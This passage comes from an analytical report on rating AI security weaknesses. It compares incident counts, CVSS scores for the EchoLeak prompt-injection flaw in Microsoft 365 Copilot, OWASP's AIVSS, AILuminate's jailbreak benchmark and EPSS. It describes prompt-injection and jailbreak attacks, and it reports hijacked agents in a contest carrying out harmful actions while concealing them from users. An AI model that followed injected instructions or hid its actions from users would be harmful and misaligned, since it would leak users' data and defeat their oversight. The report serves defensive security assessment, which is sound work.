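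Khodayari and colleagues then tested such injections in 5,200 trials, with 13 models summarising web pages. When the models received a page as plain text, the smaller ones followed the injected instructions up to 8% of the time. When the page's structure was preserved, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. The trials used text that people had actually put online, so they resemble real attacks more closely than most laboratory tests do. But they still took place in a laboratory, and an attacker gains much less from manipulating a summary than from manipulating an agent that can send emails or spend money.

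The results also can't rule out more sophisticated attacks. Both studies began by searching for known phrases, so they would miss an injection in unfamiliar words, which is what a careful attacker would write. They cover archived public pages, not private emails or documents, and Google notes that its archive leaves out most social media. Most importantly, they count injections rather than successful attacks, and an injection may sit on a page for months without any AI agent reading it.

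### What an incident count depends on

Even a complete list of known incidents would not show which model is easiest to attack. The number of recorded incidents is

attempts × success rate × share of successes detected and reported

and only the success rate is a measure of vulnerability. This invented example compares two AI assistants:

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 100,000 | 2,000 |
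| Success rate | 0.5% | 5% |
| Successful attacks | 500 | 100 |
| Share detected and reported | 20% | 40% |
| Recorded incidents | 100 | 40 |

Assistant A is ten times harder to attack than B but has two and a half times as many recorded incidents.

The number of attempts depends on what attackers expect to gain. A rational thief attacks only if the success rate multiplied by the value of a success exceeds the cost of an attempt. Suppose a developer cuts the success rate of injections against an assistant from 5% to 1%, but also lets the assistant make payments, which raises the value of a successful attack from $1 to $100. The expected gain from each attempt rises from 5 cents to $1, so attacks could become more common even though the assistant's benchmark score has improved.

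Google expects something like this to happen. In its view, attackers have made little use of prompt injection partly because it was difficult and partly because hijacked AI systems often could not carry out malicious actions reliably. More capable systems are worth more to an attacker, and AI also makes attacks cheaper to prepare. The injections found so far may therefore be crude more because attackers had little incentive than because the systems had few weaknesses. Money does not explain every attempt, since some attackers want attention or revenge, or want to keep bots off their websites.

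Attacks on the most vulnerable models can also be harder to detect. In the 2026 contest, attacks usually had to stay hidden from the user. When Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action, its answer met the organisers' conditions for concealment about 53% of the time, compared with 24% for Claude Opus 4.5. If hijacked agents behave the same way outside the contest, users of the more vulnerable model will notice a smaller share of the attacks, and incident reports will understate the gap in vulnerability between the two models.

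## Vulnerability assessment frameworks compared with academic benchmarks

Even without reliable incident counts, security teams have to decide which weaknesses to fix first. For ordinary software, they use vulnerability assessment frameworks to find, classify or rate weaknesses. Most of the tests covered so far are academic robustness benchmarks, such as RobustBench, with fixed data, rules and scoring. Frameworks that give scores usually rate one flaw in one product, including the damage it could do, while benchmarks usually measure how often attacks on a whole model succeed.

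### Catalogues of attacks

MITRE ATLAS and NIST AI 100-2, two of the best-known frameworks for AI, classify attacks but don't produce scores. ATLAS catalogues the techniques that attackers use against AI systems. It groups them by the attacker's aim at each stage, such as gaining access or stealing data, and describes cases in which people have used them. NIST AI 100-2, a taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, defines the main attacks and sorts them by the type of AI system and by the attacker's goals, access and knowledge.

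Both are useful for planning tests. A company might go through ATLAS and notice that it has tested its chatbot for jailbreaks but never for poisoned data. But the number of cases listed under a technique doesn't show how often the technique works or how many criminals use it, because many of the cases are researchers' demonstrations.

### How CVSS rates a flaw

A reported flaw in a product usually gets an entry in a public list, with an identifier called a CVE number. Most entries also have a severity score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which belongs to FIRST, a non-profit organisation for security response teams.

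FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), the current specification, has eleven base metrics. Five describe how an attacker can exploit the flaw, for example whether they need an account or the victim's help. The other six describe the damage to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the vulnerable system and of any other systems the attack reaches. An analyst chooses a value for each metric, and the resulting list, called a vector, determines a score from 0 to 10. Scores of 7.0 to 8.9 are High, and scores of 9.0 or more are Critical.

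The CVSS 4.0 scale comes from expert opinion. FIRST sorted about 15 million possible vectors (combinations of metric values) into 270 sets of similar severity and asked experts to compare them. It used the answers to rank the sets, then spread the sets over the available scores. A score shows roughly where experts would rank a flaw, so a flaw scored 8 is not necessarily twice as bad as one scored 4.

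Analysts also set the base score for the worst case. They must assume that the attacker knows everything about the flaw and that the product is set up in a way that makes the attack possible, much as researchers assume white-box access when they test a model. If a company publishes no details of a flaw, the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) scores it 10.0. The organisation using the product can adjust the base score for known attacks and its own defences, but most public databases give only the base score, and NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* warns that "CVSS is not a measure of risk".

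### The score for a flaw in Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that can read its user's emails and documents. In June 2025, Microsoft disclosed a flaw in it called EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) explains that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal private information without the user doing anything. This was a prompt injection attack, and Microsoft has since fixed the flaw.

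Microsoft gave the flaw a score of 9.3 (Critical), while NVD gave it 7.5 (High). Both used the older version 3.1 of CVSS, and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), from Spain's cybersecurity institute, listed the version 4.0 score as pending. Databases write a vector as a string of abbreviations, and the vectors behind both scores begin with AV:N/AC:L. These are the two sets of ratings, from the flaw's record in the database GCVE (2025):

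| Metric | What it describes | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Where the attacker can attack from | Network | Network |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Whether there are special obstacles to overcome | Low | Low |
| Privileges required (PR) | Whether the attacker needs an account | None | None |
| User interaction (UI) | Whether the victim has to do something | None | None |
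| Scope (S) | Whether the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component | Changed (it does) | Unchanged (it doesn't) |
| Confidentiality (C) | Loss of secret information | High | High |
| Integrity (I) | Unauthorised changes to data | Low | None |
| Availability (A) | Loss of service | None | None |

The first four metrics give an exploitability score of 3.9 in both cases. The impact score is 4.7 for Microsoft's ratings and 3.6 for NVD's. NVD's total is 3.9 + 3.6 = 7.5. The formula also multiplies the sum by 1.08 when the scope is "changed", so Microsoft's total is (3.9 + 4.7) × 1.08, or 9.3. NVD's score would rise to 8.6 if only its scope rating were changed to match Microsoft's, and to 8.2 if only its integrity rating were.

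CVSS version 4.0 replaces the scope metric with separate ratings for damage to the vulnerable system and to other systems. The separate ratings would show more clearly what Microsoft and NVD disagreed about, but they would still have to decide whether the emails and documents Copilot can read are part of Copilot.

Disagreements like this are common for at least one other vendor. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for HCL Software as of 06/05/2026* (2026) reports that HCL's ratings matched NIST's 60.6% of the time, apparently 194 of 320 ratings, with eight ratings for each of 40 flaws. In one case, HCL rated attack complexity as high and the loss of confidentiality as low. NIST rated the complexity as low and the loss as high because it saw no evidence of any special obstacle to the attack or limit on the loss. Some of these disagreements may therefore arise because the vendor knows more than it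 publishes.

### What the score leaves out

Neither Copilot score depends on how often the attack worked. Even in version 4.0, FIRST specifies that attack complexity does not depend on the time or number of attempts an attacker needs. Another metric, attack requirements, can show that an attack depends on conditions outside the attacker's control and may need several attempts. But it has only two values, so an attack that works 1% of the time could get the same rating as one that works half the time.

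The vector could be the same whether the hidden instructions worked in 90% of emails or 1%, but the difference would matter to Copilot's users. At 90%, almost anyone who received such an email would have been at risk. At 1%, an attacker would have needed about 70 independent attempts for an even chance of at least one success.

Microsoft's full vector contains some information about real attacks. It records that nobody had shown a working exploit, that an official fix was available and that the flaw was confirmed. These ratings would lower the score from 9.3 to 8.1, but databases display the 9.3. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) also recorded no known exploitation. Its separate scheme uses labels instead of a score, and these can change too. Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows that CISA first labelled the technical impact "partial", whereas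 its decision of 14 June, three days after the flaw became public, labels it "total".

A CVSS score also covers only the flaw that someone reported. After Microsoft fixed this one, its score did not show whether differently worded instructions would still work. A prompt injection benchmark could test many instructions, but if it tested only the language model inside Copilot, it would not show that the assistant could read company documents or that there was a way to send their contents to an attacker.

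Jailbreaks fit CVSS even less well. In *Beyond CVSS*, an article for the bug bounty company Intigriti, Barlow (2026) notes that AI agents can produce harmful outputs while remaining technically secure. A chatbot that explains how to make a weapon may not have leaked private data, changed any records or stopped working. If confidentiality, integrity and availability are all unharmed, the CVSS score would be zero, however dangerous the answer.

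### OWASP's score for AI agents

OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, has tried to adapt CVSS to AI agents. Version 0.8 of its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), published in March 2026, starts with a flaw's CVSS 4.0 score and raises it according to what the agent can do.

The assessor gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of ten characteristics. These include acting without human approval, controlling powerful tools, keeping long-term memory, behaving unpredictably and being able to change its own code. If F is the sum of the ten ratings, the score is

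AIVSS = (CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × F/10 × T) × M

T is 1 if attackers are exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if someone has published a working exploit and 0.5 if neither is known. M is 1 if the agent's defences are weak or absent, 0.83 if they are partial and 0.67 if they are strong.

In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually changes the goals of an online assistant so that it gives inaccurate answers. The flaw has a CVSS score of 2.1 and an F of 6.5. With T at 0.97 and M at 1, the result is 2.1 + 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97, which rounds to 7.1 and raises the flaw's rating from Low to High.

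These are six of OWASP's ten examples:

| Example | CVSS 4.0 | F | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on an agent that directs other agents | 9.4 | 9.5 | 10.0 |
| Misuse of an agent's tools | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| Errors that spread from one agent to others | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.4 |
| Impersonation with a deepfake | 7.4 | 7.5 | 9.3 |
| Poisoned memory | 5.8 | 7.5 | 8.9 |
| Gradual change of goals | 2.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 |

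Across all ten examples, the CVSS scores range from 2.1 to 9.4, but the AIVSS scores range only from 7.1 to 10.0, and seven of them are Critical. The AIVSS order differs from the CVSS order only in breaking a tie and swapping the two flaws in the middle of the table, though OWASP expects its method to change the order substantially.

The score can depend more on the agent than on the flaw. If F is 8 and the agent has no effective defences, even a flaw with a CVSS score of 0.1 and a published exploit gets 7.8. OWASP accepts this and argues that when a small flaw gets a high score, the company should restrict the agent, for example by giving it fewer tools, rather than focus on the flaw. This advice is reasonable for prompt injection, which nobody knows how to prevent completely. But scores that are both close to 8 would be little help in comparing two flaws in the same agent.

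The score also depends heavily on the assessor's rating of the agent's defences. In the tool misuse example, changing that rating from "weak" to "strong" would lower the score from 9.9 (Critical) to 6.6 (Medium). That is well below the original CVSS score of 9.4, although OWASP describes the CVSS score as a floor. Defences must be validated to be rated "strong", and an attack test could supply the evidence, but OWASP doesn't specify what attack success rate would qualify.

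OWASP doesn't allow CVSS version 3.1 scores in its AIVSS formula, so the published ratings for the Copilot flaw can't be converted unless someone first rates the flaw under version 4.0.

### AILuminate

AILuminate, from the industry and academic consortium MLCommons, is closer to an academic benchmark because it tests models directly, but MLCommons also designed it to give buyers a simple result. Its main safety test sends a model thousands of prompts covering 12 kinds of harm, uses other models to evaluate the answers, and grades the model on a five-step scale from Poor to Excellent. Most of the grades depend on how many bad answers the model gives compared with a set of reference models.

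MLCommons released version 0.5 of a jailbreak benchmark in October 2025. It measures the resilience gap, which is how far a model's share of safe answers falls when jailbreaks are used. A model that falls from 95% to 75% has a gap of 20 percentage points. One that falls from 70% to 65% has a gap of only 5 points, but it is less safe both with and without an attack. A buyer would therefore need to see the two rates as well as the gap.

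### The schemes compared

| | ATLAS and NIST AI 100-2 | CVSS 4.0 | OWASP's AIVSS | AILuminate jailbreak benchmark | Academic benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Object rated** | None; they classify attacks | One flaw in a product | One flaw in an AI agent | A model | A model, an agent or a defence |
| **Unit** | None | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 | Percentage points lost under attack | Usually the share of attacks that succeed or fail |
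| **Impact** | Described in words | Part of the score | Part of the score | Prompts sorted by kind of harm | Successes usually count equally |
| **Expert judgement** | Choosing and sorting the entries | Rating each flaw, and building the scale | Rating the flaw, the agent and its defences | Choosing prompts, attacks and judges | Choosing data, attacks and judges |
| **Repeatability** | No score to repeat | The same vector always gives the same score, but analysts choose different vectors | As for CVSS, with more ratings to disagree about | Depends on the judges and on random variation in answers | High for fixed image tests, lower for language models |
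| **Updating** | New entries or editions | New versions; users can update a score as attacks appear | Still a draft, with provisional values | New versions | New attacks, or new test sets |
| **Evidence that it predicts real attacks** | Makes no prediction | Weak for earlier versions | None found | None found | Very little |

Benchmark results also depend on expert judgement. The choice of judge alone can greatly change a success rate, as it did with the scanner Garak. A benchmark's designers make most of the choices once, for every model, whereas a CVSS analyst makes them again for each flaw. This makes benchmark results easier to compare but less relevant to any one product.

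### Predicting exploitation of ordinary software

Ordinary software has a long record of which flaws attackers have exploited, while AI largely lacks one. In *Comparing Vulnerability Severity and Exploits Using Case-Control Studies* (2014), Luca Allodi and Fabio Massacci used such records to check whether exploited flaws had higher CVSS scores than similar unexploited ones. They took this method from medicine, where researchers had used it to link smoking with lung cancer.

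Allodi and Massacci found that fixing a flaw just because it had a high CVSS score was no better than choosing flaws at random. A published working exploit was a better sign of danger, and an exploit being sold by criminals was the best. The study used an earlier version of CVSS, so it doesn't directly test version 4.0, which Massacci helped to develop.

CVSS's failure to predict exploitation matters when organisations use the score to decide what to fix, as many do. One defence of CVSS is that it was meant to measure how bad an attack would be, not to predict exploitation. An attacker may prefer a less severe flaw that is easier to use or present on more computers. The scores might also prevent some attacks by persuading companies to fix high-scoring flaws first.

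The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days, using about 1,400 signals that it updates daily, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center. The signals include published exploit code and reports of attacks. The first version, which its developers began in 2018, had only 16 variables and could run in a spreadsheet, according to Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*. Later versions use machine learning to find which signals correlate with exploitation.

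Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that version 5, the newest, released in June 2026, scored 0.633, while version 4 scored 0.514 on the same data. Guessing would score about 0.025 and perfect prediction would score 1. The value for guessing suggests that the score is the area under a precision–recall curve. If so, attackers exploited about 63% of the flaws that version 5 flagged, averaged over every share of the exploited flaws it could catch, from a few to all.

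By contrast, Empirical Security calculates that a policy of fixing every flaw with a CVSS score of at least 7.0 would cover more than half of the about 318,000 published flaws. *Introducing EPSS Version 4* (Jacobs, 2025) reports evidence that attackers exploit around 12,000 flaws each month. Even if all 12,000 scored at least 7.0, they would be less than 8% of the flaws the policy covers. Microsoft's and NVD's Copilot scores are both above 7.0, so their disagreement would not matter under this policy.

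Empirical Security develops EPSS and sells support for it, so it has an interest in a favourable comparison. Attackers often continue to exploit the same flaws, so some of the system's accuracy may come from identifying attacks that are already under way, and this advantage might not carry over to new threats. EPSS's training data can include only exploitation that someone has detected.

### The lack of outcome data for AI

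No scheme for rating AI models or agents seems to have comparable outcome data. OWASP says its lowest value for M, 0.67, is a provisional figure that the project's members agreed on, and it plans to adjust the figure when organisations report how well their defences work. OpenAI has compared forecasts of its models' behaviour with real conversations, but those forecasts mainly covered ordinary use, not attacks.

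EPSS covers AI products when their flaws have CVE numbers. On 16 November 2026, it gave the Copilot flaw a 7.2% chance of exploitation within 30 days, a higher chance than it gave about 94% of all flaws. This forecast is hard to interpret because Microsoft runs the affected service itself and had already fixed the flaw. It may reflect the attention the flaw received or the chance that someone will still try the attack. Empirical Security gives a single accuracy figure for all software, so it is unclear how well EPSS predicts exploitation of flaws in AI products.

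Building a similar system for AI would be difficult. An ordinary software flaw keeps the same CVE number for years, but jailbreaks usually don't get one. Attempts to exploit an ordinary flaw also often leave a recognisable pattern in network traffic, whereas a prompt injection can be worded in countless ways, and the model it targets may change without notice. Before anyone could train a predictive model on past attacks, companies would have to agree on what counts as the same weakness and share records of successful and failed attacks on it.

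### Combining the two approaches

Some researchers have broadened benchmarks to include more of what a security team needs to know. In *SoK*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) criticise most earlier jailbreak research for relying on the attack success rate alone. Their framework, Security Cube, also measures how consistently an attack works, how well it transfers to other models and how much time and computation it takes. For defences, it measures the fall in the attack success rate, any loss of ordinary performance and the extra resources needed. For judges, it measures agreement with people and the resources used for each verdict. They used it to compare 13 attacks and five defences, and report that the results often contradicted conclusions based on success rates alone.

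Each new measure can also be misleading. Xu and colleagues define an attack's stability as the standard deviation of its success rates on different harmful requests, with lower values meaning a more reliable attack. An attack that never works has a standard deviation of zero, as does one that works half the time on every request. An attack that always works on half the requests and never on the rest has a standard deviation of 0.5, although its results are perfectly repeatable.

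The measure of a defence's success is (α − α_d)/α, where α is the attack success rate without the defence and α_d is the rate with it. A defence that cuts the rate from 80% to 20% scores 0.75, the same as one that cuts it from 4% to 1%. The measure of a judge's disagreement with people is the difference between the success rates they report, so a judge that misses ten successful attacks and wrongly flags ten failed ones would appear to agree perfectly. These problems are manageable if readers also see the underlying success rates and the judge's error rates.

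Security Cube adds little information about the impact of attacks. Its "depth of disruption" measure is the distance between a model's internal signals for successful and failed jailbreaks, which has no direct connection with the harm an answer could do. OWASP's score covers what an agent could do but has no input for a measured attack success rate. A company could use both, but it would have to decide how to combine them.

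A single combined score makes the choice of weights hard to see. Suppose two agents share a flaw with a CVSS score of 6.0. One acts without human approval and controls powerful tools, while the other has a long-term memory and keeps poor logs. Each gets a full rating for those two characteristics and zero for the other eight. OWASP's default formula weights all ten characteristics equally, so both agents score 6.8 (Medium). If autonomy and tools counted double, the first agent would score 7.3 (High) and the second 6.6 (Medium). Many people would consider the first agent more dangerous, but OWASP gives no evidence for either set of weights.

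Publishing the components of a score helps others see how it was calculated. FIRST therefore requires anyone who publishes a CVSS score to include the vector, while OWASP makes recording the components of its score optional.

Keeping the measures separate, as Security Cube does, avoids choosing weights in advance. But a team with 1,000 flaws to fix still has to rank them, which means weighing the measures itself, perhaps less consistently than a formula would. An estimate of expected losses would need no arbitrary weights, because it multiplies the number of attacks by the success rate and the average loss per successful attack. A benchmark can help estimate the success rate and a framework can help describe the damage, but neither provides the number of attacks.
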